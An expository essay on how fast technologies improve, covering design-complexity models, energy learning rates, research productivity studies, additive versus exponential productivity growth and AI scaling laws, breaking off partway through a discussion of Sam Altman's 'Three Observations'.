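Transistors benefit greatly from shrinking. If engineers halve every dimension of a transistor, four times as many fit on the same area and each can switch twice as fast. The same volume of chip then performs eight times as many calculations per second, so A_J is −3. The calculation assumes that smaller transistors run faster, which stopped being generally true around 2004, when clock speeds stalled. Without that gain, A_J is −2 and the formula predicts that improvement will be a third slower.

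Heat engines, which include steam and gas turbines, do better when they are larger. An engine's power rises with its volume, but it loses heat through its surface, and a small engine has more surface for its volume. Basnet and Magee express power per unit of volume as

power per volume = A − B/s

where s is the engine's linear size and A and B are constants. Suppose that heat loss takes 20 percent of an engine's potential power. Halving every dimension reduces power per litre by 25 percent, while doubling every dimension raises it by only 12.5 percent. Even an infinitely large engine would gain just 25 percent.

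Blast furnaces also improve with size, because capacity depends on volume and cost mainly on surface area. Basnet and Magee cite a finding by Bela Gold that doubling a furnace's capacity raises its cost by about 60 percent, which gives 25 percent more capacity per dollar.

With K at 0.118, which corresponds to growth of 12.5 percent a year, a technology with an A_J of −3 and a d_J of 1 would improve at a rate of 35 percent a year, and one with an A_J of 1 and a d_J of 6 would improve at 2 percent. This range is nearly as wide as the 3 to 65 percent that Magee's group measured across 28 fields. Basnet and Magee chose the value of K for the simulation, so the formula can be used to compare technologies but not to predict how fast one will actually improve.

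Integrated circuits have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines. Size effects account for a factor of about three, so differences in interactions would have to account for the rest, a factor of more than two. This comparison is uncertain. Basnet and Magee say that testing the size effect properly would take reliable figures for at least ten technologies.

The two models have different implications for investment. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, more attempts to improve a technology make it cheaper, which gives Wright's law if production is used as a measure of attempts. Basnet and Magee's model gives the generalised Moore's law. They conclude that effort within a field has little effect on how fast it improves, because most of its useful ideas come from other fields.

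Total effort still matters in Basnet and Magee's model, which assumes that the number of attempted combinations grows as fast as the stock of ideas. If inventors made the same number of attempts every year, the stock would grow linearly. Basnet and Magee call the assumption of growing effort critical and support it with the roughly exponential growth of patents, research spending and the number of graduate engineers.

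Their formula also implies that the elasticity of performance with respect to cumulative attempts across all fields is A_J/d_J, ignoring its sign. Progress is therefore superlinear in total inventive effort where the size effect, A_J, is larger than the number of interactions, d_J, as it may be for transistors, and sublinear where it is smaller.

### S-curves and their ceilings

Ideas may also run out. Basnet and Magee repeated the simulation with the rule that no idea may use the same basic principle twice. Ten basic principles then allow at most 1,023 ideas (2^10 − 1), and twenty allow just over a million. With this limit, the stock of ideas follows an S-curve. Only a new basic principle, which in the model comes from advances in science, can raise the limit. In runs that began with five principles and rarely gained another, the stock grew in bursts separated by long standstills, at an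 average of about 4 percent a year.

Whether the ceiling is a thousand ideas or a million, the stock grows at about the same pace in the early years. The standard formula for an S-curve, the logistic curve, shows why:

growth rate = k · (1 − performance/ceiling)

Here k is the growth rate when performance is far below its ceiling. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 1 percent lower than k, and at 10 percent of the ceiling it is 10 percent lower. Suppose two technologies both start with a performance of 1, which at first doubles about every two years, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000.

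| Year | Performance, ceiling of 100 | Performance, ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 24 | 31 |
| 14 | 56 | 114 |
| 20 | 91 | 506 |

After six years the two technologies differ by about 6 percent. In the cost records, costs normally fluctuate by that much in a single year, so nobody could tell from the data which technology had the higher ceiling. The difference becomes clear only when the first technology is already slowing down.

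Physicists can sometimes calculate a limit well in advance, as they have for the efficiency of heat engines and solar panels. But a technology may stop improving well short of its physical limit, as American coal plants did, or keep getting cheaper after its efficiency has almost stopped rising, as solar panels did. A physical limit therefore rules out some forecasts but isn't enough to predict when progress will slow.

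### Tests against measured rates

The most direct test of the design models would compare improvement rates with tables showing which components affect which. Engineers make such tables, but each requires interviews with many specialists. In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) found only one such table for a field with a known improvement rate.

They therefore estimated interactions from the wording of patents. For each of 27 fields, they took the 100 most-cited patents and counted six words that often signal a conflict between parts or an unwanted side effect: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "failure", "disadvantage" and "overcome". In a sample they read closely, these words indicated an interaction 72 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the word.

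Fields with fewer such words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the count explains about 31 percent of the variation in rates. Predicting a field's rate from the count would give a typical error only about a sixth smaller than always guessing the average. The count may also be a poor measure of interactions, since CT and MRI scanners are complex machines but have some of the lowest counts.

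Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, found that energy technologies with smaller units had higher learning rates. Unit size accounted for a third of the variation in learning rates, even after they removed the savings from building bigger units. A large power plant can therefore be cheaper per kilowatt than a small one and still improve more slowly. Nuclear power and equipment for removing sulphur from exhaust gases had strongly negative learning rates.

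Wilson and colleagues attribute the pattern to repetition, because a company that makes many small units has more chances to learn. They also found that cheaper devices have far fewer parts. That finding does not directly support the model of McNerney and colleagues, in which connections between parts slow progress but the number of parts has no lasting effect.

The IPCC's *Demand technologies show high learning rates*, a chart of 41 technologies that uses data from Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, also shows faster learning for smaller units. In the University of Amsterdam's *Think small learn fast might be the way to go for novel energy technologies* (2020), they caution that the potential for learning also depends on how mature a technology is. If the small technologies in a sample are also the newer ones, faster learning that results from their newness may be wrongly attributed to their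 size.

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) consider customisation as well as complexity. They reviewed published learning rates and sorted technologies on a grid with three levels of each. In Roberts's interview *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggests judging complexity by whether upgrading one component means changing many others. A phone can take a larger battery of the same voltage without other changes, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart.

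Complex plants tailored to each site tend to improve slowly, because builders can apply a lesson only to the next plant, which may be years away and in another country. Solar modules, by contrast, are simple and much the same in India as in Switzerland. Other technologies need more tailoring. Rooftop solar systems need some adjustment to each building, insulating an old house needs a great deal, and biomass plants, which burn plant matter or organic waste, have to suit the local fuel. A technology can become more standardised over time. Early wind turbines varied widely, but manufacturers later developed common cores that they adapt to local winds and climates.

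Some kinds of complexity may speed up improvement. Schmidt told Roberts that unpublished work suggested fast learning requires a fairly complex manufacturing process. Making a solar module takes hundreds of steps, each of which someone might improve, while making a stone axe takes about five. Solar modules have a simple design but a complicated manufacturing process, so a single score for "complexity" could easily be misleading.

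The grid describes past differences well, but Malhotra and Schmidt already knew the learning rates when they drew it up. They call for measures of complexity and customisation that other researchers could apply consistently. Basnet and Magee, and Wilson and colleagues, also compared their measures with rates already known. A stricter test would score new technologies now and check the predictions years later.

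So far, the models are better for judging which of two technologies will improve faster than for predicting how fast either will improve. Jessika Trancik, one of McNerney's co-authors, told MIT News that their method was most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different design complexity, such as two kinds of advanced solar cell. The economist Koen Frenken concluded from it that companies and governments should spend some of their research money on simplifying existing technologies to make later improvements easier.

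## Research effort and what it buys

Nobody can count every attempt to improve a technology, so economists have used company and government records of research spending to ask whether a given amount of research still produces as much progress as it once did. The best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), found that research effort had risen steeply in nearly every field it examined, while each unit of effort produced a smaller percentage gain. People often cite this as proof of diminishing returns to investment. The figures support that reading for crops and for the economy as a whole, but for chips, the number of transistors grew much faster than research effort did.

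### How to measure effort

Bloom and colleagues begin with a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

This equation only rearranges the definition of research productivity, so it is always true. The paper tests whether research productivity stays constant, as many models of economic growth assume. If it does, a fixed number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate forever, and a government can permanently raise that rate by permanently increasing the number of researchers.

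Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Dividing by wages corrects for the fact that researchers' pay rises as an economy grows, so a laboratory of a hundred people costs more each year even if it never expands. The method also gives less weight to less talented researchers if they earn less.

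For chips, Bloom and colleagues assumed that density had doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year. They then added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment. Effort had risen 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year. Since the growth rate had stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold. They still gave a figure of more than 18 when the *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2020.

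The figure depends heavily on what counts as chip research. Companies such as IBM and Samsung make many other things, so Bloom and colleagues used the share of each company's patents that concerned semiconductors to estimate how much of its research was relevant. Different versions of this calculation give increases between 8-fold and 26-fold. In a January 2017 draft, they had put the increase at more than 75-fold. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but that is mostly due to Intel's growth from a small company that did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

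### Results outside chips

The table compares chips with crops and with the American economy. The figures for crops cover research on better seeds only.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
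| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| US total factor productivity | since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is also counted, research effort rose much less. By that measure, effort on corn rose only 5-fold and its research productivity fell 12-fold, while cotton was the only crop whose research productivity rose. Yields also depend on the weather and the inputs farmers choose. But a review for the OECD reports that American agricultural progress has also slowed by broader measures, and that changes in climate or pests cannot easily explain the slowdown.

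Medicine needs a different measure of output because life expectancy does not grow exponentially. In the United States it has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. The highest national life expectancy for women has risen by about 2.4 years per decade since 1840. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues therefore divide absolute gains rather than percentage gains by research effort.

Between 1970 and 2014, research effort in the drug industry grew by 6.0 percent a year, while the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per unit of effort fell by 3.5 percent a year. Annual approvals therefore rose by about 2.5 percent a year, so their elasticity with respect to effort was about 0.4. Even this figure may be too high, because 2014 was an unusually good year for approvals.

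Another measure of progress is the number of years of life saved as death rates fall. Bloom and colleagues use scientific publications to measure research effort in this case, because spending on individual diseases is hard to separate. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But if all cancer publications are counted, not only trials, research productivity fell only by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006. By either count, productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so ideas may become easier to find for a while in a young field.

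Case studies like these may not represent the economy, so Bloom and colleagues also examined listed American companies that report research spending. Among the 469 companies with three decades of data, research effort rose by a factor of 3.8, while sales growth per unit of effort fell by a factor of 9.2. Fewer than 5 percent of the companies had roughly constant research productivity. Boeing and Hünermund found the same pattern among companies in China and Germany in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (2020).

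The company data are weaker evidence than the case studies. Sales can rise because of advertising, acquisitions or luck. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a company's sales shrank, though including them barely changes the result. Perhaps more importantly, many companies grow quickly when they are young and more slowly later, whatever happens to their research.

For the whole economy, the measure of research effort is investment in what the national accounts call intellectual property products, which are mainly research and development but also include software, books, music and films. Effort grew by 4.3 percent a year from the 1930s, while research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year. In total, research productivity fell 41-fold, because effort rose 23-fold while growth in total factor productivity slowed by less than a factor of two.

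### Percentages and absolute gains

Chip density doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, increasing by a factor of about three million. The percentage gain per researcher in 2014 was only an eighteenth of what it had been in 1971, but because chips were already about three million times denser, each researcher added about 165,000 times as many transistors per chip.

Research effort doubled about every ten years, and density doubled five times in the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore went with a 32-fold rise in density, an elasticity of about 5. Dividing the growth rate of performance by the growth rate of effort gives the same elasticity, and this also works for the other fields. The growth rates for individual crops below are implied by Bloom and colleagues' estimates.

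| Measure of performance | Yearly growth in performance | Yearly growth in effort | Elasticity with respect to yearly effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 35% | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Corn yield | 1.4% | 7.8% | 0.18 |
| Soybean yield | 1.2% | 7.9% | 0.15 |
| Cotton yield | 1.4% | 5.9% | 0.23 |
| Wheat yield | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.20 |
| US total factor productivity | 1.5% | 4.3% | 0.35 |

Research productivity fell in all six cases, yet transistor density grew much more than proportionally with research effort, while the other five measures grew much less than proportionally. When crop protection is included, the elasticity with respect to research effort rises to about 0.3 for corn, 0.2 for soybeans, 0.5 for wheat and 1 for cotton.

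The result for chips holds for every reasonable estimate of research effort. The elasticity is 4.6 if effort rose 26-fold, and still about 3.5 if it rose 75-fold, as in the early draft. The slowdown in Moore's law does not change the result much either. If David Patterson was right that chips were a factor of 15 behind the law by 2018, density had grown by about 29 percent a year on average, and the elasticity is 4.3.

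An elasticity of 5 does not mean that research spending alone caused the gains. Chip designers benefited from advances in optics, materials science and software that their industry only partly funded, and they used ever faster computers, which were a product of Moore's law. The calculation also leaves out spending on factories, which became far more expensive. Bloom and colleagues point out that ideas from other fields would raise measured research productivity, so they could explain its fall only if they were more plentiful in the early years. But such ideas could make the elasticity look higher than it is.

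The elasticity might also differ if we measured effort cumulatively, counting all research done to date. If effort had always grown at 6.8 percent a year, the elasticity would be the same. But the industry was young in 1971. If its research up to then equaled only five years of work at the 1971 pace, cumulative effort would have grown about 52-fold by 2014, and the elasticity would be 3.8.

Delays between research and results matter less. If discoveries take five years to reach the market, we should compare performance in 2014 with effort in 2009, but the ratio stays the same if growth is steady and exponential. A delay would matter if research growth had recently sped up or slowed down.

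For an investor, spending may be a better measure of research than the number of researchers. If graduates' earnings rise 1 percent a year faster than prices, inflation-adjusted research spending grows one percentage point a year faster than research effort. The elasticity with respect to spending is then about 4.5 for chip density and 0.28 for total factor productivity.

Density is also an imperfect measure of a chip's usefulness. Clock speeds stopped rising around 2004 while research effort kept growing, so anyone who needed a faster single processor gained little from the extra research. A phone with twice as many transistors is rarely twice as useful. If users gain about the same benefit from every doubling, the total benefit has grown linearly over time, even though each doubling has required more researchers than the last.

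### The idea production function

To explain why research productivity falls, economists often use an idea production function, a formula that relates the growth of technology to research effort and to how advanced the technology already is:

growth rate of A = constant × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, such as chip density or total factor productivity, and S is research effort. The exponent λ describes the effect of more people working at the same time, and is below one if they often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder percentage gains become as technology advances. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth.

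When both A and S grow at steady rates, the left side is constant, so the right side must be constant too. S^λ then has to grow exactly as fast as A^β:

λ × growth rate of S = β × growth rate of A

Rearranging gives

growth rate of A / growth rate of S = λ/β

The left side of the last equation is the elasticity of technology with respect to effort, which is therefore λ/β in the long run. Some forecasts of AI progress rely on the same ratio. Records of steady growth can determine only the ratio, because lowering λ and β by the same proportion leaves the fit unchanged.

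Bloom and colleagues set λ to one in their main estimates, partly because dividing by wages already allows for less talented recruits. In their 2017 working paper, β is 0.2 for chips, between 0.9 and 1.8 for the listed companies, between 2.5 and 7.2 for research on seeds, and 3.4 for the whole economy. Doubling the level of technology reduces the percentage growth from a given effort by 13 percent if β is 0.2, and by more than 90 percent if β is 3.4.

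The β of 3.4 implies an elasticity of 0.29 for the whole economy, slightly below the 0.35 in the table. It is lower because growth in total factor productivity slowed during the period, and the slowdown counts as a further sign of diminishing returns in the estimate of β.

By this measure, chips had the mildest diminishing returns of the case studies with comparable values of β. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so fast. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the industry accepted the rising cost because better chips are useful in so many other industries.

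If λ is one, the formula can also be written in terms of cumulative effort. Multiplying both sides by A^β shows that A^β rises each year by an amount proportional to that year's effort. Adding up the years, and counting effort from a suitable starting point, gives

A = constant × (cumulative research effort)^(1/β)

This is the same power law as Wright's law, with research in place of production. The full effect of extra research takes decades to appear. If chip companies had doubled their research in a single year and then kept increasing it at the usual rate, an elasticity of 5 implies that density would have been about 7 times higher than otherwise after ten years, 16 times higher after twenty and 32 times higher eventually. Such a large effect is hard to believe, which is another reason to suspect that the elasticity partly reflects gains that had causes other than research spending.

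Even a technology with a high elasticity improves more slowly once research effort stops growing. If chip companies kept their effort constant, the formula with a β of 0.2 implies that density growth would fall from 35 percent a year to 21 percent after ten years and 15 percent after twenty. For the whole economy, with a β of 3.4 and constant research effort, growth in total factor productivity would fall from 1.5 percent a year to 1.0 percent and then 0.7 percent over the same periods. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

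### Disputes over the baseline

In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, the economist Brad DeLong accepted that ideas are getting harder to find as Bloom and colleagues define them, but asked why that definition should be the benchmark. If an idea is something that raises output by a fixed percentage, each one has to add more output than the last. If an idea were defined as a fixed absolute gain, ideas might be getting easier to find.

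Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They chose percentages because the growth models they wanted to test use them, and because patent counts for most of the twentieth century fitted the idea that each invention brings a proportional improvement.

Measuring absolute gains instead of percentage growth reverses the result for chips, where the gain per researcher rose enormously, but not for the other cases. Total factor productivity roughly tripled while its percentage growth per unit of effort fell 41-fold, so the absolute gain per unit of effort fell about 14-fold. For corn, the absolute gain in yield per unit of effort on seeds fell about 30-fold.

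DeLong also remarked that innovations now add less to people's wellbeing because people are so much richer. If anything, this is a reason to measure growth in percentages. Economists often assume that a 1 percent rise in income adds about as much to a rich person's wellbeing as to a poor person's, even though the rich person gains much more money. On that assumption, percentage growth per researcher reflects what research contributes to wellbeing better than absolute growth does.

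The writer Alexey Guzey and his co-authors published a broader critique in 2021, covering the definition of research productivity, the data and the use of total factor productivity. Philippon writes in *Additive Growth* (2022) that they showed the conclusion depends on the choice of productivity measure, and that many series, including American total factor productivity, do not appear to grow exponentially. If a series grows linearly, its percentage growth falls even when the number of researchers stays constant and each adds as much as before. Bloom and colleagues would count that as falling research productivity. The criticism is sound in principle, but it can explain little of their result for the whole economy, where slower growth contributed less than a factor of two to the fall.

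The data are a more serious problem. Formal research budgets leave out much innovation, such as a mechanic's improvements to a machine. If companies have moved such work into research departments over the decades, or record it more fully than they used to, measured effort has grown faster than actual effort. But the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Total factor productivity would have been linear in effort only if effort had risen about 3-fold since the 1930s, instead of the measured 23-fold.

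Total factor productivity is a doubtful measure of technology because it also rises when workers move from badly run companies to better ones. Estimates depend on what economists count as labour and capital. John Fernald's widely used series, for example, counts gains from better education as part of labour, which makes productivity growth look slower. American productivity also benefits from research done abroad, which the measure of American effort leaves out. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the data could be better but argue that reasonable corrections would not change the overall result.

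### New kinds of product

Another objection is that progress comes mainly from inventing new kinds of product. Engineers may have found it harder and harder to improve steam engines, but inventors then developed electric motors, combustion engines and semiconductors. Research productivity could fall within every field and still stay constant overall if inventors kept opening new fields.

In some growth models, however, a growing economy produces more kinds of product and divides its researchers among them. The total number of researchers rises, but the number working on each product may not, and research productivity for each product could be constant. The 41-fold fall in research productivity for the whole economy would then not show whether it fell for individual technologies.

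Bloom and colleagues answered both points with data on particular technologies and on the whole economy. Research productivity fell within chips, crops and medicines, so growth in the number of products cannot explain the whole fall. And if new kinds of product had kept research productivity constant overall, economic growth should have sped up as the number of researchers rose, but it did not. Clancy reviews further evidence in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and also concludes that improvements in many fields have required more and more research.

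They admit one gap in the argument: all the additional researchers may have worked on improving existing products, while a constant number of others kept inventing new kinds at a steady rate. They consider this unlikely because they know of no growth model that explains why the number of such inventors would stay fixed as the population grew.

Even where research productivity has clearly fallen, the reason may be that established companies do more "defensive" research, rather than that ideas have become harder to find. Defensive research is meant to protect a company's market position, so it produces less technological progress for the same effort. If so, a change in competition could partly reverse the decline.

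### Is productivity growth linear?

Philippon went further than the critics of research productivity and rejected exponential growth as the baseline. He compared an exponential model of total factor productivity with an additive one, in which productivity rises by the same amount each year.

He first fitted both models to American data from 1947 to 1983 and used them to forecast the years from 1984 to 2019. Both fitted the earlier period about equally well, but the additive model's forecast was much closer to the actual data. In that model, productivity starts at 1 in 1947 and rises by about 0.0245 every year, which is 2.45 percent growth at first and a smaller percentage in each later year. Economists have long puzzled over why American productivity growth slowed after the war, but a falling percentage rate is what we should expect if growth is additive.

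A longer test used data for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. Philippon let the trend change gradually in both the linear and exponential models, then forecast productivity ten years ahead using only what was known at each date. The exponential forecasts' errors were 30 to 60 percent larger than the linear ones. Productivity also grew linearly in Taiwan and Thailand, which are often called growth miracles.

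When total factor productivity grows linearly, output per hour grows faster than linearly, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital, which raises output further. In Philippon's version of the standard model, output per hour is proportional to productivity raised to the power 1.43. Living standards therefore rise by ever larger amounts, although their percentage growth slowly falls towards zero. The extra capital also raises the elasticity of output per hour with respect to research effort from 0.35 to about 0.5, so output still rises less than proportionally with research effort.

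Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested the two descriptions more formally on American data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942 to 1946. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom.) The models were:

additive: productivity this year = productivity last year + b + noise

exponential: productivity this year = productivity last year × (1 + g) × noise

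Both b and g could drift over time. For each year, Jones and colleagues used the data available by then to calculate each model's probabilities for different levels of productivity ten years later. A model scored well if its probability for the level that occurred was high. They added up each model's scores and converted the difference between the totals into a probability that the additive model was better.

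Until about 1960 the data did not clearly favour either model. Productivity grew slowly before the First World War, when the two curves were hard to tell apart, and its growth sped up in the 1930s, which neither model could have predicted. From the late 1960s the evidence increasingly favoured the additive model, and by 2022 that model's probability was close to one, even for someone who started with a strong belief in the exponential model.

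Exponential and additive growth take years to tell apart because their forecasts diverge slowly at first. Jones and colleagues estimate that if productivity grows by 2 percent in the first year and the typical measurement error is 1 percent, the two forecasts take about ten years to differ by twice that error.

Professional forecasters also seem to expect roughly additive growth. Jones and colleagues converted published forecasts of labour productivity into forecasts of total factor productivity. The converted forecasts from a regular survey of private forecasters matched the additive model. So did those from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, except between 2017 and 2021, when the council was too optimistic.

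The evidence is less complete than a probability close to one suggests. The calculation assumes that one of the two models is correct, but Jones and colleagues say they could not rule out a curve that bends upwards less than an exponential. They also report that the additive model forecast better for most of the 23 countries, whereas Philippon had earlier reported that it did so for all of them.

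### The breaks between straight lines

The additive description needs breaks, points at which the yearly gain jumps to a higher level. Jones and colleagues find one such break in the United States since 1890. With 1890 productivity set to 1, the yearly gain was about 0.02 until the 1930s and about 0.07 by 1950. Philippon links the change to the large-scale use of electricity. He also finds two earlier breaks in British output per person, one between 1650 and 1700, when sustained growth began, and another around 1830, and associates them with the industrial revolutions.

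Critics object that exponential growth fits longer spans of history better, and the breaks help explain why. If a break like the one in the 1930s, which raised the yearly gain 3.5-fold, came about once a century, productivity would grow by an average of about 1.25 percent a year over many centuries, even if it grew linearly between breaks. Philippon accepts that the breaks account for most of the upward curve in the historical record. The additive model therefore makes better forecasts over a few decades, while growth over several centuries looks closer to exponential. Three breaks are too few to show whether they come at regular intervals, and neither model can predict the next one.

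### Linear in time is not linear in effort

Steady additive growth would support the claim that progress is linear in investment only if investment had been constant. But measured research effort grew exponentially. The table combines Philippon's yearly gain of 0.0245 with Bloom and colleagues' figure for average growth in research effort since the 1930s, 4.3 percent a year.

| Year | Total factor productivity | Growth in that year | Research effort | Elasticity with respect to yearly effort |
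|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 1 | 0.57 |
| 1983 | 1.88 | 1.3% | 4.7 | 0.30 |
| 2019 | 2.76 | 0.9% | 22 | 0.21 |

In this calculation, productivity rises by about 0.4 each time effort doubles. The first gain takes one additional unit of effort, the second takes two and the third takes four. Productivity therefore grows with the logarithm of effort, which is even slower than a power law because the elasticity keeps falling.

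Jones and colleagues interpret their results differently, suggesting that β in the idea production function is close to one for the whole economy, far below Bloom and colleagues' 3.4. With λ and β both equal to one, a constant research effort produces linear growth. But if effort grows by 4.3 percent a year, so does the yearly gain in productivity, and growth is exponential again. A β of one is therefore consistent with a constant yearly gain only if the effort that matters has hardly grown since the war. Jones and colleagues do argue that research budgets are a poor measure of innovation. But if the budgets are even roughly right, American productivity has been strongly sublinear in research effort.

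## AI performance against computation and money

AI developers can train the same kind of model many times with different amounts of computation and record how well each one performs. This is close to rerunning history with a bigger budget, which economists who study research cannot do, and they also have to infer effort from budgets. The AI experiments show steeply diminishing returns. On some other measures, though, AI systems have improved about as fast as the computation behind them has grown, or faster.

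### The first scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the number of parameters, the amount of text or the computation used in training.

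Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When they made the best use of each computing budget, the results followed a power law:

loss = (constant / computation)^0.050

The formula held over eight orders of magnitude of computation. Doubling the computation cuts the loss by about 3 percent. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten before the loss reached zero, but they saw no sign of flattening.

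Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a larger computing budget between a bigger model and more text. With ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found instead that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had used one training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than necessary, and many of their models were very small.

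Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much computation as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it did better on a wide range of tests. The improvement came from dividing the computation differently between model size and training text.

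Their formula for the loss has three parts:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the error that no model can avoid, because people's writing is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors from having too small a model and too little text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fit turned out to be wrong, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

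loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

It implies that about 20 tokens per parameter is best, which is the ratio Chinchilla used. The original numbers had implied about 70.

A ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that budget doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, so a developer who expects heavy use has a reason to train a smaller model on more text. The exponents also vary with the data and the method, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as "a local empirical model" rather than a universal theorem.

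### What a fixed cut in error costs

If model size and training text grow in the best proportion, the corrected formula implies that the part of the loss above the floor is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.178. Halving that part takes about 49 times as much computation (2^(1/0.178)). The table starts from a model of Chinchilla's size, and its last column converts the loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct next token.

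| Computation | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.97 | 13.9% |
| 49 | 0.078 | 1.90 | 15.0% |
| 2,400 | 0.039 | 1.86 | 15.6% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.82 | 16.2% |

By this estimate, Chinchilla was within 9 percent of the lowest possible loss. Multiplying its computation by 49 would reduce the total loss by only 4 percent.

Kaplan and colleagues' formula sets no floor on the loss. Its exponent is 0.050, so halving the total loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. Under the corrected formula, Chinchilla's total loss can never halve. The figures of 49 and a million therefore measure different things, but both describe a quantity that is extremely sublinear in computation.

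### Chess, Go, weather and oil

Returns like these also occur outside language models. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computation in five fields. In each field, performance rose by a roughly constant amount every time computation grew tenfold. The elasticities in the table come from separate power-law fits.

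| Field | Gain from ten times the computation | Yearly growth in computation | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 38% | 0.05 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 95% | 0.05 |
| Temperature three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 51% | 0.04 |
| Shapes of proteins | 6.7 points out of 100 | 145% | 0.04 |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | Success rate up 43 percentage points | 70% | 0.11 |

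Each extra move that a chess program looks ahead multiplies the number of sequences it has to consider. If a player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means considering 10,000 sequences, and looking six moves ahead means considering a million. Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the blocks' length, width and height takes eight times the computation.

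Rapid growth in computation compensated for the low returns. The computation behind American weather forecasts grew 51 percent a year, or tenfold every five and a half years, which should have cut the error in three-day forecasts by about 0.06 degrees a year. The error did fall at that rate, from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.

The records cannot establish how much of the gain computation caused, and may exaggerate its effect, because satellites, data and programs improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues argue, however, that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computation helps. Weather forecasters, for example, test whether a faster computer would be worth buying by running a model for longer than a real forecast would allow.

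Differences in computation account for 88 percent of the variation in the strength of chess programs. But Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern program could have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion, on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later. Better programming must therefore have contributed much more than the remaining 12 percent. The other results vary in quality. The protein figures come from only five observations, and the oil figures come from a single company whose success rate, at a constant level of computation, was falling by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out.

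The elasticity of 0.05 for chess also depends on the rating scale. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score ten times as much as the weaker one. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about four. If performance is measured in odds instead of rating points, its elasticity with respect to computation is 0.6, twelve times as high.

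### Altman's reading and Ord's

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accepts that returns diminish. In *Three Observations* (2025) he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that social and economic value grows "super-exponentially" as intelligence rises in equal steps. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

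The conclusion depends on the third observation. Suppose first that value merely grows exponentially with intelligence:

intelligence = a·ln(resources)

value = exp(k·intelligence) = resources^(a·k)

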